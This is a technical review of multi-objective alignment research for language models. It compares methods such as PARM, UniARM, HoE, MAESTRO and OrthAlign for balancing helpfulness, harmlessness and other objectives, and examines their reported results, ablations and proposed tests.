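The other experiments don't clearly favour either explanation. If mixing between objectives were the main problem, adding a third objective should make it worse and widen UniARM's lead, yet its lead in hypervolume was smallest on the three-objective task. Limited flexibility could explain this, because three objectives need six scale and shift vectors and B₂ has only four columns to build them from. But the assistant experiment also used different models, shorter answers and a smaller λ, any of which could have reduced the lead.

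When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models steered a larger base model, Alpaca-65B, UniARM's lead over PARM in hypervolume roughly halved. Any feature mixing inside PARM must have been unchanged, so the size of the lead depends on the base model as well as on the features inside the reward model.

Some fairly small experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could raise the rank of the part of PARM that depends on α, or add a scale for each objective to PARM's existing adapter. If either change closed the gap with UniARM, flexibility would be the more likely cause. They could also let UniARM rescale only a few of each layer's outputs and measure how much of its lead remains.

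### Erratic scores in the sample answers

The most specific evidence for entanglement comes from answers to two prompts, each tested at 11 weightings. PARM's scores moved erratically, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign of entanglement. They cite, for example, the stereotype prompt, where PARM's helpfulness score rose by 3.05 as the weight on helpfulness fell.

On the same prompt, UniARM's helpfulness score also rose as the weight on helpfulness fell. It was −0.36 at a weight of 0.6, 0.96 at 0.5 and 2.67 at 0.4, a total rise of 3.03. On the other prompt, which asks for help with damaging a classroom, the score rose from −1.79 to 1.56 as the weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2. If such rises indicate entanglement in PARM, they also indicate it in UniARM.

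Across the two prompts, helpfulness rose when its weight fell in 6 of PARM's 20 steps and in 4 of UniARM's. These rises total 17.2 points for PARM and 6.4 for UniARM, so UniARM was smoother. But with only two prompts and one answer per weighting, the difference could come from the reward model or from chance.

Xie and colleagues also object that PARM's scores on the classroom prompt cluster at the extremes instead of changing smoothly, but this may not be a mistake. PARM's answer for helpfulness alone scored 8.31 on helpfulness and −34.50 on harmlessness, and its standard refusal scored −5.69 and 15.69. If we compare these two answers by the weighted sum of their scores, the refusal is better whenever harmlessness has more than 22% of the weight. A system that followed the weights perfectly would therefore jump from one answer to the other at that point.

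On this reading, PARM switched far too late, because it was still suggesting ways to damage the room when the two weights were equal. UniARM also switched late, since at equal weights it called vandalism a bad idea but then suggested graffiti and told the user to avoid getting caught. Someone who reads the weights as proportions would prefer UniARM's gradual change, but MIP would then be the wrong measure of success.

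### Baselines that moved between papers

Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues ran the same older methods on the same safety task, so their results give a rough idea of how stable the numbers are:

| Base model | Method | HV, PARM paper | HV, UniARM paper | MIP, PARM paper | MIP, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| | MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
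| | GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| | PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 114.76 | 111.72 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| | PARM | 121.73 | 120.85 | 3.46 | 3.52 |

Every hypervolume is slightly lower and every MIP is higher in the UniARM paper than in the earlier PARM paper. Such a consistent pattern probably has a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the maximum answer length, which was 1,024 tokens for PARM and 512 for UniARM.

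But the length limit doesn't easily explain GenARM's result with Alpaca-7B. Its MIP rose by 0.98, while the other five rose by 0.06 to 0.21. Something else probably differed, perhaps the training run. GenARM's larger rise matters for the earlier argument that separately trained reward models cause misalignment, because it shrinks PARM's lead over GenARM on MIP from 1.79 to 0.97.

The change in baseline scores between the two papers also affects how reliable UniARM's own gains are. MoSLoRA without the extra loss beat PARM by 0.48 on MIP, which is half the change in GenARM's score between the papers. Its hypervolume lead of 14.6 is more convincing, because the largest change in any baseline was 4.4.

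### Studies that look inside reward models

Determining whether a reward model's features are entangled requires examining its internal signals. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for this kind of work, describes such studies of reward models as rare. It also notes that ordinary reward models should be easier to study than language models because they produce a single number, which is read off along one fixed direction. ARMs lose some of this advantage because their reward is a sum of log-probabilities over many tokens.

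One approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's internal signals while the model stays fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) probed the final internal state of a range of reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No model ranked high on all six. For example, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 reached 90.9% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness, while one based on Gemma reached 54.5% and 71.7%.

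Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some qualities or that the training methods may balance them poorly. Their experiment doesn't test whether two qualities depend on the same features, because each probe is trained and scored on its own. Some probes may also have learned little. Two unrelated models both scored 54.5% on harmlessness, and five all scored 90.9% on complexity, as would happen if the probes gave every answer the most common label.

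They did find a link between probe results and behaviour. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a language model. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated with the language model's win rate at above 0.8. More training data could have improved both, so the internal features may not have caused the better behaviour.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind MOD) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hope is that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. The team applied the autoencoder to reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and looked for the features that differed most between the chosen and rejected answers in safety data. GPT-4o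 then rated these features for relevance to safety, which left 32.

Shi and colleagues used these 32 features to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly. When they reversed the labels on a small share of those pairs and retrained the reward model, its safety score fell substantially, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. This suggests that safety and general chat quality are at least partly separable, although reversing safety labels would probably damage safety more than chat however the features were arranged. The chat score is also weak evidence about helpfulness on dangerous requests, where the two objectives conflict most.

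The clearest evidence that two objectives share internal signals comes from language models rather than reward models. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares models trained with DPO on different preferences and identifies the neurons most involved in each. The neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped heavily, while the neurons for other objectives overlapped much less.

The experimenters then copied the activity of the shared neurons from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety. In all three models tested, the answers became more helpful and less safe. In one of them, the helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and the harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made the answers safer and less helpful. In that same model, the harm score fell by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. The proposed explanation is that safety and helpfulness require different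 patterns of activity in the same neurons.

This is good evidence for sharing, but not for the fault that Xie and colleagues describe. The overlap appeared in models trained separately for each preference, with no two-part adapter that could have caused it. If anything, it supports UniARM's design for a different reason, because when two objectives need different activity in the same neurons, it makes sense to rescale those neurons according to the user's weights.

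### A test that would measure entanglement

An experiment of this kind on PARM and UniARM could test the explanation directly:

1. Train both adapters several times from different random starting points, with and without the extra loss.
2. Collect answers that people have rated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, with equal numbers of all four combinations. In ordinary data the two ratings are correlated, so a probe for one could succeed by detecting the other.
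3. Use probes to find the internal directions that predict each rating.
4. Remove the harmlessness directions and measure how much worse the reward model becomes at predicting preferences on each objective. Then do the same with the helpfulness directions.
5. Remove random directions of the same size, to see how much damage any removal does.

A simple measure of entanglement is the accuracy lost on the other objective divided by the accuracy lost on the target. If removing the harmlessness directions lowers harmlessness accuracy from 80% to 60% and helpfulness accuracy from 75% to 70%, the measure is 5/20, or 0.25. It would be near 0 if the features were separate and near 1 if both objectives relied equally on the same features. Researchers could also probe the outputs of PARM's shared and α-dependent parts separately to check whether each has learned what Xie and colleagues say it has.

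If the entanglement explanation is right, PARM's features should be more entangled than UniARM's, and training runs with more entanglement should follow the user's weights less closely. Those results would still only show a correlation. A decisive test would change the entanglement itself, for example by adding a penalty for overlapping features to PARM's training while keeping its rank and other losses the same. If PARM then followed the weights more closely, entanglement would be a cause of the misalignment. If the overlap fell but PARM followed the weights no more closely, the greater flexibility of UniARM's adapter would better explain UniARM's results.

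## Whether each objective needs parameters of its own

PARM and UniARM steer a frozen language model, but the question of how many parameters to share also comes up when developers train the language model itself to serve every preference vector. Two recent papers give opposite answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that a single undivided model cannot do well along the whole Pareto front. Their system, HoE, has separate adapters for the objectives and for some mixtures of them. Lee and colleagues argue that one model with one adapter can cover the front if it reads the weights in its prompt and trains on the right preference vectors, which is what MAESTRO is meant to achieve. If a model serves some users badly, Li and colleagues would suspect that it has too little capacity, while Lee and colleagues would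 suspect that it had too little training on those users' preferences.

### Stating preferences in the prompt

By 2011, reinforcement learning researchers were feeding preference weights into a network as an extra input. Two methods from 2024 developed the idea for language models.

Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt. Developers score a set of answers with every reward model, add the scores to the prompts, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the corresponding answers. At inference time, a separate function turns the user's preference vector into target scores, so developers need to know the range of each reward in advance.

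Target scores can be impossible to meet. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no such summary exists, a model trained to hit targets may behave unpredictably. In the paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment, the user instead specifies a direction, given by a vector v whose squared entries sum to one, and the model is trained to maximise the weighted sum of rewards v₁r₁ + … + v_kr_k.

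The entries of v can be negative, unlike the weights in a preference vector. Suppose one answer scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, and another scores 60 and 30. The longer answer wins 92 to 66 with v = (0.8, 0.6), but the shorter one wins 30 to 20 with v = (0.8, −0.6).

Wang and colleagues train the model by repeatedly giving it a random prompt and direction, having it write several answers, and fine-tuning it on the one with the highest weighted score. On Mistral-7B, this let users control the balance between helpfulness and verbosity, the only objectives in the experiment, with performance competitive with DPO.

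### How HoE builds and mixes its experts

Li and colleagues make two arguments against a single model. Parameters tuned for one objective often harm another, and preference vectors also compete with each other. They say that a model trained evenly across all weightings does worse at (0.5, 0.5) than a model trained only for (0.5, 0.5). They cite earlier papers for this and illustrate it with a schematic diagram. HoE therefore splits the problem into regions:

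1. Developers take one fine-tuned model per objective and subtract the pre-trained weights from each, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made.
2. They compress each change into a low-rank adapter. For a mathematics model, they set the smallest 40% of the entries to zero, kept the 128 strongest components and multiplied the result by 1.9.
3. They merge the changes into a further adapter for a mixture such as (0.5, 0.5). The merging method strengthens changes that suit all the objectives and weakens those that conflict.
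4. They train routers, each for one preference vector. A router is a single linear layer in each part of the network. It reads the internal state at each token and decides how much to use each nearby adapter. The adapters stay frozen.

When a user supplies a preference vector, the system writes it as a mixture of the vectors of nearby experts, a term that covers both adapters and routers. In Li and colleagues' example, the user wants 5/9 helpfulness, 3/9 harmlessness and 1/9 humour. The mixture gives 2/9 to the helpfulness adapter, 3/9 to the adapter for all three objectives equally, and 4/9 to a router for helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The combined votes set the adapter weights w_j, and each layer computes

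h = W₀x + w₁B₁A₁x + … + w_mB_mA_mx

The stated rule of using the nearest experts does not quite produce this example. A router for helpfulness and humour is nearer to the user than the helpfulness adapter, but replacing the adapter with that router would require a negative weight to get the right vector. In practice, the system presumably has to choose experts that surround the user.

All users share the original weights W₀ and the pool of adapters. If HoE had only the single-objective adapters and set w equal to the preference vector, it would be Rewarded Soups with compressed specialists. The merged adapter improves results in the middle of the Pareto front, and the routers let the mixture vary by layer and token, whereas Rewarded Soups uses a fixed average.

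The routers also replace the weighted sum with the smallest value of α_i(R_i − z_i), which they are trained to maximise. Here R_i is the average reward on objective i and z_i is a target for it. With equal weights and a target of 10 for each objective, the three answers scoring (9, 1), (5, 4) and (1, 9) have largest shortfalls of 9, 6 and 9, so (5, 4) wins, although no weighted sum would select it. But R_i is an average, as with MOPO's thresholds, so a mix of the two extreme answers does better still.

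### HoE's results

The detailed results here come from the preprint of the same title by Li, Du and colleagues (2025), which covers 14 objectives on six benchmarks. The conference version covers 16 objectives on eight benchmarks.

In seven two-objective tests, HoE's front was better than those of Rewarded Soups and MOD at every weighting, and it came close to models trained separately for a few preference vectors. HoE also beat Rewards-in-Context in five of the seven tests. But on helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict strongly, Rewards-in-Context was slightly ahead at a few weightings, even though it is a single model and HoE uses separate adapters. Li and colleagues attribute this to Rewards-in-Context's online training, in which the model learns from its own new answers.

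A three-objective test used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from datasets that none of the methods had trained on. HoE had the highest score in 11 of 14 settings. Some of its scores on one of the datasets, HelpSteer2, are hard to explain (PAD is another method that steers generation):

| User's priorities | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Rewards-in-Context | PAD | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 2.36 |
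| Harmlessness only | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| All three, including humour | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

For a user who cares only about helpfulness, Rewarded Soups, MOD and HoE each use only the helpfulness specialist. Li and colleagues say they gave all three methods the same specialists, so the scores in the first row should be nearly equal, but HoE's is about three times as high. Better handling of interactions can't explain this gap, since there is nothing to combine. The scaling factor in step 2 might explain it, because a factor larger than the compression requires would push the adapter further than the original fine-tuning did. Li and colleagues chose this factor using test results. In the third row, where the system must balance helpfulness against harmlessness, HoE scored lower than all four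 other methods.

A five-objective test used HelpSteer, which rates answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, Rewards-in-Context 61.1, MOD 60.0 and Rewarded Soups 58.2. When complexity and verbosity received a third of the weight each, HoE's complexity score rose by only 0.4 and its verbosity score by 1.8. For Rewards-in-Context, the same scores rose by 2.9 and 6.1, but correctness fell by 8.3. HoE responded less to the user's weights but still had the higher weighted score, about 55.1 to 54.0, because its answers were better overall.

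With three objectives, HoE took 1.23 times as long to run as a single model, while MOD took 3.1 times as long. Li and colleagues call HoE "predominantly training-free" because its routers have only 8 million parameters to train. That count excludes the specialists, which must be trained first.

### What the ablations say about separate parameters

Li and colleagues began with two single-objective adapters and added experts to them:

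| Added to the two adapters | Effect on the front |
|---|---|
| One router | Modest gains at particular weightings |
| One merged adapter | Large gains near its own weighting, weaker elsewhere |
| One merged adapter and one router | Nearly complete front |
| Two merged adapters | Close to separately trained models, with diminishing returns |

A few experts are enough for two objectives. The main experiments used one merged adapter and one router whether there were two, three or five objectives, rather than a separate expert for every region of preference.

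These results are good evidence that a fixed average of specialists can be improved, but weaker evidence that a single model lacks capacity. A merged adapter is calculated from the specialists with no further training, so its benefit comes from a better way of combining them. The ablation also omits the comparison that Li and colleagues' argument needs, which is a single adapter of the same total size trained across all the weightings.

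A multi-task experiment supports specialised routers more directly. Li and colleagues compared HoE with LoRAMoE, which trains its adapters together and mixes them with one router. LoRAMoE did well on summarisation and mathematics but had trouble distinguishing harmful requests from similar but harmless ones. HoE, which has routers specialised for the helpful and the safe assistant, did better on these requests. But the two systems' adapters were also trained differently, so the routers may not account for the whole difference.

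### MAESTRO's choice of training preferences

MAESTRO uses one rank-64 adapter, trained with reinforcement learning, and has no parameters specific to an objective or a region. Its prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The adapter must learn to apply the percentages.

Lee and colleagues focus on which preference vectors the model sees in training. Earlier methods draw these vectors from a fixed distribution, often a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates non-negative weights that sum to one. It has a positive parameter c_i for each objective, and the average weight on objective i is c_i divided by the sum of all the parameters. With c = (1, 1), all two-objective vectors are equally likely. With (5, 5), most are close to equal weights, and with (0.5, 0.5), most are near the extremes.

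Of the three settings, (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model produced only a small part of the front. All these runs used the same model and adapter, so capacity can't explain the difference. The difference is the strongest evidence that coverage in training matters.

MAESTRO lets the distribution change during training, in a game between the model and an "adversary" that sets c:

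max over the model, min over c, of E[α₁r₁ + … + α_kr_k], with α drawn from Dirichlet(c)

The model tries to raise the weighted reward, while the adversary shifts the distribution towards preference vectors where the reward is low. Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers eight prompts, each with a preference vector drawn from the current distribution.
2. The adversary updates each parameter to c_i · exp(−ηg_i). If vectors with a high weight on objective i earned less than average, g_i is negative and c_i grows.
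3. The model answers 64 prompts with vectors from the new distribution, and reinforcement learning updates its adapter.

With η = 0.1, the value used for two objectives, a g_i of −0.5 raises c_i from 1 to about 1.05. In step 2, the adversary replaces each raw reward with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the answer compares with the others in the batch. This stops the objective with the widest range of rewards from dominating. But the batch has only eight answers, all to different prompts, so the adversary must be reacting partly to noise.

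The method uses a distribution instead of the single worst vector because the worst vector can change abruptly from one update to the next, and training on it alone would neglect everything else. Limits on c keep the distribution spread out.

A low reward is only a rough guide to where the model needs more training. Suppose the best possible answers score (8, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 8) on two objectives. A perfect model earns 8 at either extreme and 5 with equal weights, so the adversary would keep pushing towards equal weights even though the model had nothing left to learn there. The gap between the model's reward and the best achievable reward would be a better signal, but measuring it requires a separately trained model for each weight vector.

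On BeaverTails, the weighted reward was lowest near the centre, and Lee and colleagues infer that the adversary concentrates there. That is puzzling for humour and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, where a fixed concentration on the centre did so badly. Starting from a uniform distribution may protect MAESTRO, but none of the paper's figures shows how c changed.

### Where MAESTRO wins

Lee and colleagues compared methods on Llama-2-7B over five random seeds. The worst-case figure is the lowest weighted reward at any preference vector they tested:

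| Task | Method | HV | MIP | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| | Bone Soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| | Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails, humour and helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| | Bone Soup | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
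| | Rewards-in-Context | 4.55 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| | Panacea | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Summarisation, quality and faithfulness | Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| | Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| | MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's leads were much larger than the variation between seeds. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO had the outermost front for harmlessness and helpfulness and was about level with Bone Soup for humour and helpfulness. With three objectives on BeaverTails, it covered a wider region than the two soup methods and Rewards-in-Context.

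On summarisation, MAESTRO leads Bone Soup in hypervolume by only 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.111, which is too small a lead to count as a clear win. It came third on MIP and fourth on the worst case, the measure closest to what the adversary is meant to improve. Rank agreement showed that the two summary scorers are nearly independent, so choosing different preference vectors can help little.

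The baselines weren't all at their best. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soup without its extrapolation step, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set, and they had to reimplement Panacea. MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also writes the weights into the prompt, hardly responded to changes in the weights in this set-up, although its original paper reported a well-spread front with a larger model and full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that MO-ODPO depends on how easy the starting model is to steer, and they leave it out of the main comparison.

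MAESTRO was the cheapest method to train:

| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| Bone Soup | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| One model for each of 11 vectors | 101.94 |

Each of the 11 separate models took about 9.3 GPU-hours, so MAESTRO serves all the vectors for roughly the price of one.

When Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. They also asked a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness for humour and helpfulness, changing only the prompt. It covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the untrained model given the same prompts. The model had no training on humour, so it seems to have learned something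 general about following percentages, although it had already been trained on helpfulness.

### Too little capacity or poor coverage

Lee and colleagues support their method with a proof that assumes one set of parameters can come within some small ε of the best achievable reward at every preference vector, which Li and colleagues deny. Under this assumption, the same parameters also come within ε of the best achievable worst-case reward. Lee and colleagues estimate ε by comparing MAESTRO with separately trained models, which it matches or beats. But any separately trained model that MAESTRO beats was not optimal for its preference vector, so the true gap could be larger.

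The experiments also cover different ground:

| | HoE (2025 preprint) | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Main language models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
| Objectives at once | Up to five | Up to three |
| Tasks | Dialogue, summarisation, mathematics | Dialogue, summarisation |
| Rival single models trained for many trade-offs | Rewards-in-Context | Rewards-in-Context, Panacea, MO-ODPO |
| Variation between seeds in the results tables | Not reported | Reported |

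Lee and colleagues discuss HoE but don't test it. Rewards-in-Context, the main baseline the two papers share, learns by imitating answers with known scores, so outperforming it is little evidence of what a single model can do with reinforcement learning. MAESTRO's results are evidence against the strong claim that one model can't be competitive across the front, at least for two objectives and a 7-billion-parameter model. The results don't show whether one model would still be competitive with five objectives, a setting where HoE has been tested and many more trade-offs are possible.

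The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a third possible cause of weak spots. A specialist is trained on one reward at full weight against this penalty. In a shared model, each of k rewards has an average weight of 1/k but the penalty is the same, so behaviour common to all users may change too little. Dividing the penalty by the number of objectives improved MAESTRO's fronts, but those runs also allowed the model to move further overall, so the smaller penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

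The most useful direct comparison would train a single adapter and an HoE-style set of experts from the same base model, each once with uniformly drawn preference vectors and once with vectors chosen by MAESTRO's adversary. All four systems would need the same number of trainable parameters and the same compute budget, including training the specialists, and each would need its own tuned penalty. If the single adapter matched the experts when trained with the adversary, coverage of the preference vectors would be the main problem. If the experts stayed ahead with either set of vectors, dividing the parameters would itself matter.

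Even then, the experts might do better because their routers react to the text rather than because a single adapter is too small. To test capacity, researchers could train the single-adapter model further on the preference vector where it falls furthest behind a well-trained separate model. They would have to keep training on the other vectors at the old rate, so that ordinary forgetting was not mistaken for a lack of capacity. If performance on the weak vector improved and the other scores held, the model had seen too few examples of that trade-off. If the other scores fell, and fell less when the experiment was repeated with a rank-256 adapter, capacity would be the better explanation. Running the test with two objectives and again with five would show whether the answer changes as the number of trade-offs grows.

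## Whether conflict comes from training updates or from prompts

Even a model with plenty of capacity that is trained on every preference vector can lose what it learned about one objective while it trains for another. Some researchers attribute this interference to updates that push the weights in incompatible directions, and have designed training methods that separate the updates or look for a direction that works for every objective. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the conflict to the prompts instead. When a prompt asks for help with a crime, for example, few answers are both safe and useful, however the weights are updated.

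### Conflicting gradients

The *gradient* of a score points in the direction of parameter change that raises the score fastest. If g_i is the gradient for objective i, a small step d changes that score by about g_i · d, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two gradients *conflict* when g₁ · g₂ is negative, so they point more than 90 degrees apart. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other score.

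Take a model with two parameters and gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), so that g₁ · g₂ = −0.5. Per unit of step size, the scores change as follows:

| Step | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ = (1, 0) | +1 | −0.5 |
| g₂ = (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1.25 |
| Sum, (0.5, 1) | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| g₂ without its conflicting part, (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Although the gradients conflict, their sum improves both scores. A weighted sum also improves both unless the weights are lopsided. The first score falls if g₂ has more than 2/3 of the weight, and the second falls if g₂ has less than 2/7.

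The last row removes the conflict by subtracting from g₂ the part that lies along g₁:

g₂ − [(g₁ · g₂)/(g₁ · g₁)] g₁ = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

This step does not change the first score and keeps 80% of the gain on the second. Both results hold only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move.

Gradients can conflict even when the objectives involve no trade-off. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) uses a toy problem in which two losses both reach zero at (0, 1), but their gradients at the starting point, (0.8, −0.2), are about 138 degrees apart. On the Pareto front, two non-zero gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no small step improves both scores. Choosing better update directions can therefore bring a model to the front, but not past it.

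### OrthAlign keeps updates apart

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train for one objective after another and try to stop each round from damaging the last. (They are a different team from PARM's.) Their method works as follows:

1. Train a rank-16 adapter for the first objective, usually harmlessness.
2. Use singular value decomposition to list the directions in which the adapter changes each layer's output, from strongest to weakest.
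3. Reserve the strongest directions for harmlessness and choose some of the others for the next objective. To decide how many, raise the strength of k unused directions to the average strength of the used ones, then rescore the model on safety data. Keep the largest k for which the reward stays at about two-thirds of its original level or higher.
4. Train for the next objective, multiplying each update by a projection matrix that removes everything outside the chosen directions.
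5. Limit the size of each update, measured by the most it can stretch any input, to a maximum τ.

The stability claim concerns how strongly a layer can amplify its input. After T updates,

‖W + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + Tτ

If the original layer stretches inputs by at most 10 and τ is 0.5, three updates can raise the maximum to no more than 11.5. This bound follows from the size limit alone, so it would hold even if every update went in the same direction. Orthogonality adds only that the updates cannot cancel each other in the weights. Neither the bound nor orthogonality measures how safely the model will behave.

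In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained two models for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order. Harmlessness is the share of safe answers to harmful requests, helpfulness is a win rate on general requests, and truthfulness is a score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These results come from the 2025 preprint of the paper, which later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference:

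| Model | Helpfulness and truthfulness data | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-SFT | UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 |
| | | OrthAlign | 87.30 | 71.57 | 66.58 |
| | HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.92 | 72.91 | 66.50 |
| | | OrthAlign | 91.34 | 68.83 | 67.69 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | UltraFeedback | DPO | 27.11 | 72.91 | 66.55 |
| | | OrthAlign | 78.00 | 75.51 | 65.28 |
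| | HelpSteer2 | DPO | 39.23 | 73.16 | 66.01 |
| | | OrthAlign | 88.12 | 67.08 | 65.34 |

OrthAlign's abstract reports "single-preference improvements" of 34.61% to 50.89%, all of which are percentage-point gains in harmlessness over plain DPO. Helpfulness changed by between −6.1 and +2.6 points, and truthfulness by about a point either way. OrthAlign's main effect is therefore to greatly reduce how much safety training the model forgets, though helpfulness sometimes drops slightly.

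### Orthogonal updates can still change old behaviour

A weight update can change earlier behaviour even when it is orthogonal to the update that trained that behaviour, contrary to OrthAlign's premise. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the model refuses a request when the first is larger than the second. Safety training changes only the first output, so that a harmful request produces (3, 0) and the model refuses. Helpfulness training then changes only the second output, which makes its update orthogonal to the safety update. If it raises that output by 4 on the same request, the result is (3, 4) and the model complies.

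The old behaviour in this layer is guaranteed only if the new update has no effect on harmful requests. That requires limiting which inputs the update responds to, whereas OrthAlign's projection limits which outputs it changes.

Lin and colleagues check the reward in step 3 because unused directions can start to matter once training strengthens them. In their measurements, strengthening 12 more directions, all orthogonal to the original 16, reduced the average reward on safety data from 3.72 to 2.50. Harmlessness also fell in the trained models, from 93.8% to 81.3%, as the rank available for the helpfulness update rose from 12 to 26. Helpfulness hardly changed above rank 14.

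The accompanying proof does not limit how much an update can reduce safety. It shows that an orthogonal update raises the safety score, where higher means safer, by at most ½λ‖Δθ‖². Here Δθ is the update and λ is the greatest curvature in the permitted directions. The proof also assumes that the safety score never curves downward, but it does near a maximum, which is where successful safety training should leave the model. Reversing the sign would give a useful limit on the damage, but only for directions chosen by curvature, and OrthAlign chooses them from the adapter.

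Reversing the order of training provides another check. When harmlessness was trained first, it ended at 88.1%, close to the 90.4% from safety training alone. When helpfulness was trained first, it ended at 61.9%, losing more than half of the gain that helpfulness training alone had produced, from 50% in the starting model to 77.2%. If orthogonality were enough to prevent interference, it should have protected helpfulness as well.

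### Does safety have directions of its own?

OrthAlign would be better justified if safety training used directions that mattered only for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the weight change from general alignment, or from fine-tuning on safe answers alone, and found its strongest directions.

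They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of this update that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. If those directions were specific to safety, removing them should have changed harmfulness with little loss of accuracy. Removing the safety directions also reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate either way.

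In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay along the safety directions. This made mathematics training more effective and harmful training more harmful than keeping the part along random directions. They conclude that any update along the safety directions has a large effect. When they compared the updates with each other, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

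This is only one study, and it used mathematics to measure usefulness, so it doesn't test whether safety and helpfulness share directions on dangerous requests. It also covers only directions that a linear method can find. Still, its results fit the heavy overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons in the activity-copying experiments described earlier.

They also suggest another reason why OrthAlign might work. By avoiding the strongest safety directions, it may keep later training out of the directions where updates have the largest effects of any kind. It also confines that training to a few directions, which could limit the damage whichever directions they are. Even randomly chosen directions would be almost orthogonal to the safety ones, because in a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random direction has on average only 0.4% of its squared length in the span of any 16 given directions.

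Training with the same number of random directions and the same size limit would show how much the choice of directions matters, but Lin and colleagues varied only the number of directions. Still, OrthAlign's helpfulness scores were usually close to DPO's, so OrthAlign can't simply be weakening all later training.

### Choosing a common direction

Other methods train for all the objectives together and look for a step that improves each of them. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes a weighted average of the gradients, choosing the non-negative weights that make the resulting vector as short as possible. In the two-parameter example, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46, and the step is (0.31, 0.46), which raises both scores by 0.31. Any other step of the same length would raise at least one score by less.

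MGDA favours objectives with small gradients because it shortens the combined vector. An objective that has almost finished training has a small gradient, so it can take nearly all the weight and stall the others. Vári-Kakas and colleagues divide each gradient by its current loss before choosing the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. This gives more weight to objectives that seem far from their optimum. On the toy problem, their method reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, while standard MGDA stalled.

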